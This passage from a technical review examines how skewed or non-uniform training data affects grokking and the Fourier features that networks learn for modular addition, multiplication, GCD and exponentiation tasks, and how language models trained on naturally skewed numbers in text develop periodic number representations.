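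When they removed the rare subclasses entirely, test accuracy plateaued. When they kept a few examples, the networks eventually classified the rare subclasses correctly, long after fitting the training data. This happened even with f = 0.01 in larger training sets. With 4,000 examples, f = 0.01 leaves 10 in each rare subclass and 990 in each common one. As in Gilley's experiment, a small amount of coverage was enough for a network to generalise, but the skew slowed it down.

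The second dataset has ten subclasses in each class, with subclasses of the same class close together. The networks generalised late even when some subclasses were missing from training. The missing points were near others of the same class, so the network could extend what it had already learned, and test accuracy was high from the start. The effect of a gap therefore depends on whether the remaining examples carry information about the missing ones.

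The introduction to *Grokking Explained* also announces a check on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The plan was to cluster the images of each digit and unbalance the clusters, but the paper gives no results from this check.

These experiments support the claim that imbalance can delay generalisation, but they do not establish that distribution shift is the main cause of grokking. Carvalho and colleagues multiplied all the initial weights by eight, and they list large initial weights among the causes of grokking that earlier studies proposed. Without runs at the normal scale, we can't tell how much of the delay came from the imbalance. The networks also grokked on small balanced datasets, and the researchers attribute this to a shift that small samples create by chance. By that definition, nearly any small training set has a distribution shift, which makes it hard to test the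 claim that shift causes grokking.

In modular addition, the delay between fitting the training data and generalising can change while the data stay the same. Mohamadi and colleagues eliminated this delay by changing the scale of the initial weights, although the network then took longer overall to generalise. They trace grokking to the change from a kernel regime to feature learning. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, trained on 40% of the pairs for modulus 71 and saw grokking with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay. If distribution shift alone caused grokking, changing the initial scale or the weight decay should not have made such a difference.

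In Tian's theory, the training data can determine which features a network learns without being the reason it learns them late. The theory treats each learned feature as a peak in an energy function that depends on the data. For modular addition with an odd modulus and a quadratic activation, the full table produces only single-frequency peaks, all of the same height. A large enough sample preserves those peaks, while too small a sample creates other peaks that do not generalise.

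The subclass results transfer only partly to modular addition because closeness between inputs means something different there. The distances between Carvalho and colleagues' data points are informative before training begins, and a linear classifier can separate the classes. One-hot residues are all equally far apart, and no linear classifier on one-hot operands can compute their sum modulo p. A missing pair therefore has no informative neighbours until the network learns features that create them. Once the network has a complete Fourier circuit, every pair supports the same rule, including pairs with very different operands.

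Good coverage of one addition task does not necessarily make up for poor coverage of a related one. Singh and colleagues trained a transformer on two moduli together, with 35% of the pairs for one and varying shares for the other. When the second share fell to 25%, the network did not generalise across both tasks. It did generalise after learning from the output probabilities of networks already trained on each modulus, though its accuracy at 25% was still imperfect. Changing the modulus, which Singh and colleagues call a distribution shift, changes the rule itself, whereas skewed sampling changes only how often each example of the same rule appears.

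## Experiments on larger arithmetic tasks

Several research groups have deliberately skewed the training data for larger arithmetic tasks, usually because their networks learned poorly from uniform data. The tasks include sums of up to 128 terms, products of large numbers modulo 67, and greatest common divisors. The studies vary how many terms of a sum are zero, how often examples repeat, or how many operands are small. Nearly all measure accuracy without examining the weights, so they can show whether skew helps a network learn a task but not which Fourier features it learns.

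### Sums padded with zeros

In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024, revised 2025), Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues trained transformers to add N numbers modulo q, with N from 16 to 128 and q from 257 to 974,269. They were motivated by cryptography, because machine-learning attacks on a family of new encryption standards depend on learning such sums. There are more than 10³⁸ ways to choose 16 numbers modulo 257, and each network trained on 10 million of them, seeing each one ten times. The networks improved gradually and did not grok.

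The skew comes from padding some inputs with zeros:

1. Draw n, the number of random entries, from 1 to N. In the main version, the probability of n is proportional to 1/√(N − n + 1), so n = N is the most likely value.
2. Draw n values uniformly from the q residues.
3. Fill the other N − n positions with zeros and shuffle the list.

For N = 16, 15% of the training sums have 16 random entries, 3.8% have only one, and the average is 10.3. This skews every marginal, because each position holds a 0 in about 36% of draws instead of the 0.4% expected under uniform sampling. It also makes the operands dependent, because a 0 in one position makes zeros elsewhere more likely.

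The test inputs were always uniform. A prediction counted as correct if its error was at most 0.5% of the modulus, which random guessing achieves about 1% of the time. With N = 16 terms and q = 257, a network trained on uniform inputs scored 1.2%, roughly the same as guessing. The same network scored 99.8% when trained on the padded inputs and 99.7% when trained with every n equally likely. With 128 terms, the three scores were 1.3%, 96.1% and 92.7%.

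Networks can learn shorter sums from uniform inputs. With q = 3,329, uniform training reached 90% test accuracy after 4.5 million examples for six terms and 51.1 million for 15, but never reached it for 18. With the same training settings, training on padded inputs took 4.1 million, 8.15 million and 9.35 million examples, respectively. The benefit of the skew therefore grew with the number of terms. These results give no reason to expect a large benefit for two terms, where uniform sampling already works.

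The addition experiments also cannot show frequency selection, because the input contains a Fourier feature before training starts. Saxena and colleagues encoded each number t as the point (cos(2πt/q), sin(2πt/q)), which supplies only frequency 1, and the network gave its answer as a point on the same circle. The paper also tests networks with ordinary learned vectors on products of 16 numbers modulo 97. Counting answers within 1% of the modulus as correct, skewed training reached 100% accuracy, against about 2% for uniform training. Those networks had to develop their own representation of the residues, but the paper reports only their accuracy.

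### Divergence or easier sums

Saxena and colleagues attribute the improvement to the distance between the training and test distributions. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For N = 16, the divergence was 0 for uniform training, 25.2 for the main padded version and 35.4 when every n was equally likely. They conclude that an intermediate divergence works best.

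The divergence is a poor explanation because it does not depend on what kind of input has become more common. Its best value also changed with the length of the sum, from 25.2 for 16 terms to 193.7 for 128. A simpler explanation is that padding supplies easier sums. Under uniform sampling, every answer is still equally likely when 15 of the 16 entries are known, so a network has to combine all 16 before its predictions can improve. With padding, some sums have only one random entry, so the network can learn to copy it, then learn to add two entries, and so on.

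The order of learning fits this explanation. In a network trained on 64 terms, accuracy rose first on the inputs with the fewest nonzero entries and later on those with more. Easier examples also helped when they were shorter inputs instead of padded ones. On parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, networks trained only on 32-bit strings scored 50.3%, about chance. Adding shorter strings to the training data raised accuracy on the 32-bit strings to 100%.

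To show that zeros are not special, Saxena and colleagues padded the inputs with an arbitrary fixed number K instead. For 128 terms modulo 257 and K = 160, 97.9% of predictions were within 1% of the modulus, compared with 98.2% for zeros. They take this as evidence that the shift in distribution matters, regardless of which number is repeated. But padding with K also provides easier sums. Subtracting K from every entry and NK from the answer turns an input padded with K into one padded with zeros, so both explanations predict the same result.

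A different skew could distinguish the two explanations. For example, each of the 16 entries could come from a fixed random set of 40 residues 95% of the time and from the other 217 residues otherwise. The divergence from uniform sampling would again be about 25, but there would be almost no short sums. Networks should learn from this distribution about as well as from padded inputs if divergence is the cause, but fail if the cause is easier sums.

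The comparison with curricula also suggests that easy sums help, whether they come first or throughout training. A curriculum changes the training data over time, usually from easy to hard. Saxena and colleagues first trained on inputs in which at least half the entries were zero, then on inputs with fewer zeros or the whole dataset. They tried several switching points, learning rates and weight decays, and compared the best curriculum with a fixed mixture over eight runs. For 16 terms modulo 257, both methods averaged 99.7%. For 128 terms, the fixed mixture was more reliable, averaging 95.8% with little variation, while the curriculum averaged 85.1% and varied much more.

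### An easier target with uniform inputs

Kikuchi and colleagues object that padding makes the training inputs differ from the test inputs. Their method keeps the inputs uniform and changes some of the labels. With probability r, the label is the sum modulo Kq, where K is an integer greater than 1, and otherwise it is the usual sum modulo q. For eight terms modulo 97, they used K = 4 and r = 0.4. If the terms add up to 500, the usual label is 15 and the auxiliary label, modulo 388, is 112.

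In the version with learned token vectors, the network has Kq possible answers during training but uses only the first q at test time. The two labels never conflict among those q answers, because a number that leaves a remainder below q when divided by Kq leaves the same remainder when divided by q. A second version uses the circular encoding and adds another pair of coordinates at the angle 2πx/(Kq). These coordinates provide a slower wave that completes only 1/K of a cycle over the residues.

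The auxiliary modulus usually beat padding when data were scarce. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers after ten passes over 1 million training examples.

| Encoding | Terms | Modulus | Padded inputs | Auxiliary modulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned tokens | 8 | 97 | 74.9% | 90.1% |
| Learned tokens | 16 | 97 | 1.1% | 81.9% |
| Learned tokens | 32 | 31 | 38.7% | 96.5% |
| Circular | 16 | 257 | 63.8% | 99.4% |
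| Circular | 64 | 433 | 11.4% | 53.8% |

More training data narrowed the gap between the auxiliary modulus and padding. For 128 terms modulo 974,269, training on 1 million examples put 97.0% of answers within 5% of the modulus from the correct value with the auxiliary modulus, and 9.5% with padding. With 10 million examples, the shares were 100% and 93.9%. The paper's abstract gives the 97.0%, 9.5% and 93.9% figures for 64 terms and training sets a tenth as large. Every run made ten passes over its data, so a smaller dataset also meant less training.

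Kikuchi and colleagues also report that padding is fragile. They trained 16 variants of a transformer with learned tokens on eight terms modulo 97, changing the normalisation, bias terms, initial weights and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Accuracy with padding ranged from 0.9% to 98.5%. In one case, removing the bias terms cut accuracy with padding from 74.9% to 1.2%, while accuracy with the auxiliary method rose from 90.1% to 91.5%. But two variants with dropout scored 97.2% and 98.5% with padding and only 17.5% and 14.2% with the auxiliary modulus. The researchers acknowledge having no direct evidence that the mismatch between training and test inputs causes the fragility.

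The success of networks trained with auxiliary labels on uniform inputs is still strong evidence against the divergence explanation, because the divergence is zero for these inputs. The paper does not tabulate the ideal baseline, networks trained on the same inputs without the labels. However, the failure that Saxena and colleagues found for 16 or more terms makes it likely that the labels were essential for long sums.

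Kikuchi and colleagues argue that both methods help by making the total wrap around the modulus less often. Padding with zeros cuts the average number of wraps by about a third. But fewer wraps cannot be the whole explanation. With modulus 257, padding with 160 worked as well as padding with 0, even though it made training sums of 128 terms wrap about 69 times on average, compared with 64 for uniform inputs.

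A narrower spread in the total fits both sets of results better. If each entry is an angle on the circle, the total of 16 uniform entries has a standard deviation of 1.15 turns. This falls to 0.29 turns when only one entry is random, whatever fixed number fills the other positions, and to 0.19 turns for 16 uniform entries with an auxiliary modulus of 6q. A narrower spread makes the answer change more gently with the inputs, which should be easier for a network to learn. This is an inference from the two set-ups, and neither paper tests it directly.

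Kikuchi and colleagues' token-based runs come close to testing how skewed sampling affects Fourier features, since the networks learned modular addition from skewed inputs without a built-in wave. Analysing the learned vectors could show whether they contain Fourier features and which frequencies they use. Padding with zeros should not favour particular frequencies, for the same reason that making 0 alone more common does not. Neither should padding with another number, since renaming the numbers makes it equivalent to padding with zeros.

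### Repeating a random subset

Skewed sampling can also help without making any individual problem easier. In *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers to multiply two whole numbers between 1 and 1 million modulo 67. Each network had 35 million parameters and was trained on 600 million examples, counting repeats. They mainly varied how many of those examples were distinct.

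When every training example was new, none of 30 runs learned the task. Accuracy was 3.0%, the same as always answering 0. With 50 million different examples, each used 12 times on average, accuracy rose to 59.5%, and 7 of 25 networks reached 99%. With 10 million or fewer, the networks overfitted and failed.

A lack of residue pairs cannot explain the failure with new examples. There are only 67² = 4,489 pairs, so 600 million examples cover each one about 134,000 times on average. But the network receives each number as digits in base 1,000 and has to work out the residue from them. Since 1,000 ≡ 62 ≡ −5 (mod 67), a number with digits d₁ and d₀ has the residue d₀ − 5d₁ modulo 67. For 2,003, this gives 3 − 10 = −7, which is 60 modulo 67. Repetition may help with this step, which the small experiments don't need because their inputs are one-hot residues.

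Charton and Kempe then repeated some examples more than others. In their two-set training, a fraction p of the draws comes from a small random set of S examples, and the rest come from a much larger pool. They report 92% accuracy when 25 million examples were repeated 18 times and 150 million were used once, and 68% when 2.5 million were repeated 60 times and 450 million were used once.

The 92% figure is probably too high. In a table covering 26 networks with the same settings, 14 reached 99% accuracy and 6 never exceeded 50%, so their average accuracy can't have been higher than about 88%.

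#### Example weights without skewed residues

Repeating a random subset of examples makes some examples far more common than others but hardly changes the distribution of residues. Among 25 million random examples, each residue appears about 373,000 times in each position, with a typical chance variation of 0.2%. Each pair of residues appears about 5,570 times, with a variation of 1.3%. The answers therefore stay nearly uniform too.

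This would not work for an addition table with p = 97, where each residue pair is a single example, so repeating a random subset of the pairs directly changes the distribution over residue pairs. In the multiplication task, each residue pair corresponds to about 220 million different pairs of numbers, so when some of them are repeated, the others still represent the same residues.

#### Effective sample size

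The effective sample size lets us compare the different kinds of repetition on one scale. The figures below combine this calculation with Charton and Kempe's results after 600 million draws.

| Training examples | Effective sample size | Networks above 50% | Networks at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All single-use | 600 million | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 100 million, used equally | 100 million | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
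| 1 million for 10% of draws, rest single-use | 87 million | 0 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| 5 million for 25% of draws, rest single-use | 73 million | 5 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| 50 million, used equally | 50 million | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 25 million for 75% of draws, rest single-use | 44 million | 20 of 26 | 14 of 26 |
| 2.5 million for 25% of draws, rest single-use | 38 million | 24 of 26 | 15 of 26 |
| 25 million, used equally | 25 million | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
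| 10 million, used equally | 10 million | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The networks did best with an effective sample size of roughly 40 to 50 million, whether the repetition was even or uneven. Uneven repetition may still have an advantage, since about half of the networks trained this way reached 99%, compared with 28% of those trained on 50 million equally used examples. With about 25 runs in each group, this difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

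A smooth skew gives the same pattern. Charton and Kempe put 100 million examples in random order and sampled the i-th with probability proportional to e^(−βi/N), where N is the number of examples and a larger β means a steeper skew. Accuracy reached about 70%. The best results came at β = 4.8, where all 25 networks passed 50% accuracy, and β = 3.6, where 13 of 25 reached 95%. The effective sample sizes at these values were 41 million and 53 million, respectively. Only 6 networks passed 50% at β = 2.1, where the effective sample size was 74 million, and only 4 did at β = 11.5, where it was 17 million.

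Effective sample size alone does not guarantee learning, however. When each batch of 64 examples came entirely from the repeated set or entirely from the rest, accuracy fell to about 4%. With mixed batches, the same settings had averaged at least 67%. The overall sampling probabilities were the same, so how examples are grouped into gradient steps must also matter. Charton and Kempe do not explain why.

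The pattern also fails for greatest common divisors, the other main task in the paper. The score is the number of divisors from 1 to 100 that a network predicts correctly. Training on a single set of 1 million examples gave a score of 21. Drawing a quarter of the examples from a set of 50,000 and the rest from a set of 100 million gave a score of 69, although the effective sample size was only 0.8 million. The large pool of rarely used examples was clearly important here.

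### Helpful and harmful skew

Uneven repetition helped Charton and Kempe's networks, while steep Zipf weights made Gilley's small addition networks unstable. Gilley's weights were much more uneven. The most common example was thousands to millions of times as likely as the rarest, compared with about 37 to 120 times in the best smooth distributions for multiplication. With the steepest Zipf law, one pair held 61% of the weight, whereas no example in the two-set multiplication runs made up more than about one in 5 million draws.

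Subset size is probably the most important part of this difference. A repeated set of 2.5 million examples contains every pair of residues hundreds of times, so a network that fits it sees plenty of evidence for the rule. Gilley's steepest weighting put nearly all the weight on ten pairs, which a network can easily memorise. Charton and Kempe also found harm in their own task when the repeated data became too narrow, with failures at 10 million equally used examples and weak results at β = 11.5.

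The optimiser might also matter, but the evidence is limited. Charton and Kempe compared Adam without weight decay, Adam with a decay of 0.01, AdamW with the same decay, and Adam with dropout. With unlimited data, two-set training scored between 66 and 70 in all four cases, and ordinary training scored between 24 and 30. They tested only greatest common divisors, although the caption of the results table says modular multiplication. They also did not test plain gradient descent or a weight decay near Gilley's 1.0, which is a hundred times larger than theirs. The results suggest that the benefit does not depend on one version of Adam, but strong weight decay could still be a cause of Gilley's collapses.

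The multiplication networks also could not learn from single-use examples, so skew could improve the result, while Gilley's network already learned addition under uniform weights. Gilley kept measuring test accuracy after the network had learned the task. The multiplication results are counts after a fixed number of examples, so they give little information about whether a network would keep its solution with longer training.

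None of the multiplication results transfer directly to a skew over residues. The repeated subset was random, so it did not favour any residue and barely changed the theory's first-order terms, whereas a Zipf law over operands does change them. The experiments do show that unequal example weights are not harmful in themselves.

### Skewed operands in other tasks

Skewing the operands helped networks a great deal in learning greatest common divisors. Charton and Kempe cite Charton's earlier results for numbers up to 1 million, where networks trained on uniform operands learned at most 22 of the first 100 divisors. With log-uniform operands and a similar adjustment to the distribution of outcomes, they learned 91. In a log-uniform distribution, the probability of a number n is roughly proportional to 1/n, like a Zipf law with exponent 1 in which numbers are ranked from smallest to largest.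 Half of the operands are below 1,000, compared with 0.1% under uniform sampling.

Using this distribution only for the small repeated set had a much weaker effect. The best score was 72.6, compared with 69.4 for the best random set. Repeated sets made up of small numbers, common divisors or rare divisors did not beat the best random set. A skew in the whole training distribution can therefore have a large effect even if the same skew in a repeated subset does not.

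Africa and colleagues found a similarly large benefit in modular exponentiation. Their transformers calculated aᵇ mod c, with a and b up to 1 million and c up to 100. The test below uses uniform operands with balanced outcomes.

| Training operands | Outcomes left as they fall | Outcomes balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 13.2% | 28.1% |
| Log-uniform | 80.4% | 79.2% |

Africa and colleagues suggest that log-uniform operands help by reducing the imbalance among outcomes. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because in their own experiments, balancing the outcomes directly raised accuracy only to 28.1%, and doing so made almost no difference when the operands were already log-uniform.

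One alternative explanation is that the operands are smaller. In base 1,000, half of the log-uniform operands fit into a single digit, so the network trains on many short problems, as it does with padded sums. Another is that examples repeat often, because the effective number of values for each operand under this distribution is only about 195 out of a million. Among 10,012 sampled examples with the outcome 91, only 512 were different. A test with small operands and no repeated examples would help to separate these explanations.

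Wrong answers also differed between rare and common inputs. When one partly trained network failed on problems whose correct answer was 91, it usually answered 19 on common inputs and 1 on rare ones. Africa and colleagues suggest that the network defaulted to 1 on rare inputs.

Africa and colleagues also examined the network's vectors for the numbers 1 to 100. They reduced the vectors to two or three dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and compared them before and after accuracy for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 suddenly rose from about 20% to 100%. The vectors moved towards the centre but did not form clear groups by parity, prime factors, residue modulo 5 or several other properties.

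Such plots can miss Fourier features, because a network that uses several frequencies may spread them over many dimensions. Africa and colleagues did not compute the vectors' frequency content. They swapped activations between inputs to find which attention heads mattered. The heads in the last decoder layer were enough to preserve the network's accuracy when aᵇ was smaller than c and so needed no reduction. This result locates part of the calculation but does not show how the network represents residues, or whether uniform training would have produced a different representation.

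#### When changing the distribution does not help

Changing the training distribution made learning worse on the Collatz sequence. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained networks to predict a long step in this sequence. The step starts from an odd number and replaces n with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves it until the result is odd. Starting from 7, the first loop gives 11, 17 and 26, and one halving gives 13, so the loop lengths are k = 3 and k′ = 1.

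Although the starting numbers were uniformly distributed, the operations they required were strongly skewed toward short loops. Half of all odd numbers have k = 1, a quarter have k = 2, and each further length is half as common as the one before. The networks generally learned the short, common loops first.

Charton and Narayanan tried to help with the rare lengths by making every k from 1 to 16 equally common in training. In another version, they made the probability of k proportional to 1/k. They left the distribution of k′ and the test set unchanged. The effect depended on the base in which the network read and wrote its numbers:

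- In even bases, accuracy was usually similar or lower. Base 24 rose slightly from 99.7% to 100% with equally common lengths, while base 50 fell from 89.5% to 49.3%.
- In odd bases, the original accuracies ranged from 25% to 89%. Under both new distributions, they fell to 1.3% or less.

The researchers suggest that networks using odd bases need the natural skew to start learning. The results for padded sums are compatible with this, because flattening the distribution removed many easy examples. Inputs with k = k′ = 1 make up 25% of the natural data but only about 3% when every k is equally common. The study analysed the networks' predictions and errors but not their weights, so it does not show whether changing the distribution altered the learned features or prevented useful ones from forming.

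## Language models trained on naturally skewed numbers

Numbers in ordinary text are distributed non-uniformly, because people write small and round numbers much more often than others. Language models trained on this text still develop periodic number features and use them to add. The comparison with modular addition is indirect, because these models mostly add without a modulus and learn about numbers from prose as well as arithmetic.

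### The distribution of numbers in text

In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus. Small numbers are more common than large ones, and round numbers are more common than their size alone would predict. Writers mostly spell out 1 to 9 and use numerals from 10 to 999,999, so a count of numerals understates how common the smallest numbers are. In *Numbers in Context*, Woodin and Winter hand-labelled 3,600 examples from American English. Round numbers dominated among quantities, as did years among numbers between 1,000 and 10,000.

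Training data for language models has a similar skew. Under Benford's law, which describes many real-world collections of numbers, the leading digit d has probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30.1% of numbers begin with 1 and 4.6% with 9. *Benford's Curse* (2025) finds that the digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte training collection, closely follow this law. Log-uniform operands, like those in the experiments on greatest common divisors, also follow it. Other distributions do too, so the match does not determine the probability of each number.

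A preference for round numbers strengthens particular Fourier periods. A wave's period is the distance over which it repeats, so among the numbers 0 to 999 a wave with period 10 has frequency k = 100. If every multiple of 10 is more common than its neighbours by the same amount, the excess adds equally to periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, and to no other nonzero frequency. Extra multiples of 5 add to periods 5 and 2.5, and the general decline with size adds mostly to long periods. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, counted the numbers 0 to 999 in a training corpus of about 10 billion tokens, the units into which a model divides text. The counts alone had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

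### Periodic features and how models use them

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260. It answered 99.7% of unseen sums correctly. Some layers raised the logits of all numbers near the right answer, while others raised those of all numbers with the right remainder, such as every even number when the answer was 108. The second pattern produced peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

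To test whether the model needed these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long-period or the short-period waves from the layers' outputs, with the dividing line at a period of about 10. They did this separately for the attention layers and for the MLP layers, the ordinary two-layer networks between them. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Layers filtered | Long periods removed | Short periods removed |
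|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit these separate roles. Without short periods in the attention layers, answers were roughly the right size, with errors of less than 6. Without long periods in the MLP layers, the last digit was usually right but the answer was off by 10, 50 or 100.

Pretraining supplied the short-period waves. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy, had no short-period peaks and was often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54.0% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when it was given fixed, pretrained number vectors. The addition data weighted every pair equally, so the waves here came from skewed text rather than uniform sampling. This doesn't show that skew helps, because text differs from an addition table in many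 other ways. The task also differs from modular addition, since sums up to 520 never wrap around.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without fine-tuning. The models added operands from 0 to 99 with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe each number's internal representation as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100.

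Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching. They ran a model on a sum with the wrong first operand, replaced its internal state at that operand with the helix's approximation of the state for the correct operand, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. In GPT-J it rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the true internal state, 6.13 with a general-purpose fit that had as many dimensions as the helix, and 3.09 with a polynomial fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, and deleting the helix from the internal state did about as much damage as deleting the whole state. GPT-J also appears to build a helix for a + b by the rotation method known from small networks, although they could not isolate the step that combines the two operands. The evidence for a helix for a + b was weaker in Llama.

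The list of periods is partly a modelling choice. Kantamneni and Tegmark included a period of 100 because its wave was strong and because people write numbers in base 10. The peak at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361, probably because no Fourier frequency over 361 numbers has a period of exactly 2.

Both studies show that models can learn and use periodic features despite a heavy skew. Neither can show that the skew determined the periods, because decimal notation favours the same ones. Evenness repeats every 2 numbers, the last digit every 10 and the last two digits every 100. The tokeniser may also matter, since it determines which numbers have their own vector.

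### Separating skew from notation

Fu and colleagues separated some of these causes by training language models with about 300 million parameters on altered versions of the same text. Their tokeniser gives every number from 0 to 999 its own token, so the model does not receive the digits separately.

Fu and colleagues distinguish a peak in the Fourier spectrum from a feature that reveals a number's remainder. To test for the second, they trained a linear classifier to predict the remainder from the number's vector, and scored it from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect. The two measures can give different results. For example, raw counts have a peak at period 10 because round numbers stand out, but a count alone doesn't show whether a number ends in 3 or 7. Fu and colleagues also prove that a set of vectors can have arbitrarily high power at a given period while a linear classifier does barely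 better than chance.

In the transformer, every version of the text produced nearly the same peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, but the scores for remainders modulo 10 varied widely:

| Change to the training text | Score modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Context limited to two tokens | 40.6 |
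| Number sequences swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn independently | about 0 |

For the last row, Fu and colleagues replaced each number with a random draw from the overall distribution, which removed any relation between a number and its context. Numbers then differed systematically only in how common they were. If all numbers had been equally common, no period could have had an advantage except by chance, for the same reason as in the renaming argument for the uniform addition table. The peaks must therefore come from the skewed distribution. This is good evidence that skewed sampling can determine which periods appear in a network's weights, as the early-training equations predict for a different task.

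But the features that skew alone produced were not much use. They did not reveal remainders, and a model pretrained on the redrawn numbers learned six- and nine-digit addition more slowly than one pretrained on the original text. Useful features depended on the words and numbers around each number. All the altered texts kept the overall distribution of numbers, so these experiments do not show whether useful features would form without any skew, or whether they would have different periods. Skew and notation are also hard to separate in natural text, because people who count in tens round to multiples of ten.

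An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer but scored at chance. Adding residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, raised the LSTM's score modulo 10 to 39. Switching the transformer's optimiser from Muon to AdamW lowered its score from 85.4 to 72.1 but barely changed the peaks. A Fourier spectrum alone is therefore weak evidence that a network trained on skewed data has learned to use periodic features.

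#### Training on addition alone

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on addition alone, and notation had a clear effect. The operands had up to nine digits, and the tokeniser split each number into groups of three. Each group of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a carry, so the task contains modular addition. Models trained with either Muon or AdamW had peaks at the expected periods and near-perfect scores for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10.

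These operands were not uniform, because Fu and colleagues stratified them by length, which presumably made short numbers far more common than under uniform sampling. Clean periodic features evidently still appeared, but this is a weak test because the last three digits of a longer operand are still roughly uniform.

When every operand and sum fitted in one token, the features varied with the optimiser and random seed, and the scores stayed near chance. Training covered all roughly 500,000 pairs whose sum is at most 999. None of those sums wraps around, so the data are equally consistent with addition modulo 1,000 and modulo 1,111. The gap in coverage is structured, since the missing pairs are the ones that would have identified a modulus.

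The periods changed with the base. Six-digit addition in base 10 gave perfect scores modulo 2, 5 and 10, and base 15 gave perfect scores modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the scores stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues attribute the base-16 result to 16 being a power of 2, with no factors that would split the task into independent smaller ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because a prime modulus doesn't split the task either, and small networks still learn Fourier features for it, at frequencies that look arbitrary.

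### Symmetry in co-occurrence

Periodic features can also come from the way words appear together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, analysed word embeddings, the vectors that simple models learn from which words appear near each other. Let P(i) be the probability of word i and P(i, j) the probability that i and j appear close together. For a family of words such as the months, they assume

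P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(d)

where d is the distance between the two words, for example the number of months between June and August. This leads to waves in three steps.

1. The embedding model in effect works from a matrix with entries 2[P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]. The factor P(i)P(j) cancels, leaving 2[C(d) − 1]/[C(d) + 1], which depends only on distance.
2. If the words form a circle, each row of the matrix is a shifted copy of the row above. Sine and cosine waves are therefore its eigenvectors, as they are for the shift tables in modular addition.
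3. The embedding contains these waves at strengths set by the matrix's eigenvalues. If it has too few dimensions for all of them, it keeps the strongest.

The first step removes the effect of skewed marginals, so December could be ten times as common as February without changing the prediction, as long as the association between months depends only on the distance between them. If that association decays exponentially with distance, low frequencies are the strongest, so the months lie mainly on a circle, with one turn per year.

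Real text has only approximate symmetry. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured this symmetry for the months in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Distance alone explained 87% of the variation in the matrix. Perfect symmetry would give the sine and cosine waves of each frequency equal eigenvalues, but in the real data the eigenvalues in each pair differed slightly. The months still formed approximate circles, with successive months a median of 31 degrees apart on the first (ideally 30) and 66 degrees apart on the second (ideally 60). The cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels.

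Karkada and colleagues consider larger departures from symmetry. Years form a line with two ends instead of a circle, and the theory predicts waves that complete a non-integer number of cycles. For unevenly spaced items, such as the US states on a map, the theory gives no exact formula, but slowly varying patterns still dominate. The months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues deleted all 144 month-to-month entries from the matrix, because seasonal words such as "ski" also carry information about the time of year. The deleted entries matter less as the number of seasonal words grows.

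A smooth decline with distance favours long periods, so it cannot explain periods 2, 5 and 10. Short periods would require the association between numbers to depend on something like their last digits. Text does seem to contain some pattern of this kind. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, word2vec, a standard embedding method, scored 29.3 modulo 10, well above chance but far below the transformer.

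The theory does not transfer directly to modular addition either. If the operands are independent, P(a, b) = P(a)P(b), so the matrix for the operands is zero however skewed their marginals are. Fourier features must then come from the three-way relation between a, b and the answer. The theory applies to the earlier example where b is usually close to a, because the association depends only on the distance between them. It favours low frequencies there, as do the early-training equations.

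### Accuracy on common and rare numbers

Models can have periodic features and still do worse on rare numbers. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested several GPT-style models on tasks including arithmetic and unit conversion, and compared their accuracy with how common each problem's terms were in their training text. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of terms than for the rarest tenth. Current models are much stronger, so the gap may now be smaller.

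This result measures accuracy and does not show how the model computes its answers. It is also a correlation, and common numbers tend to be smaller, which can make the arithmetic easier. The patching experiments do examine the mechanism, but Kantamneni and Tegmark used only sums that the model got right, so the experiments do not show how it fails. The two studies leave open whether errors on rare numbers arise when the model represents the numbers, combines them or produces an answer.

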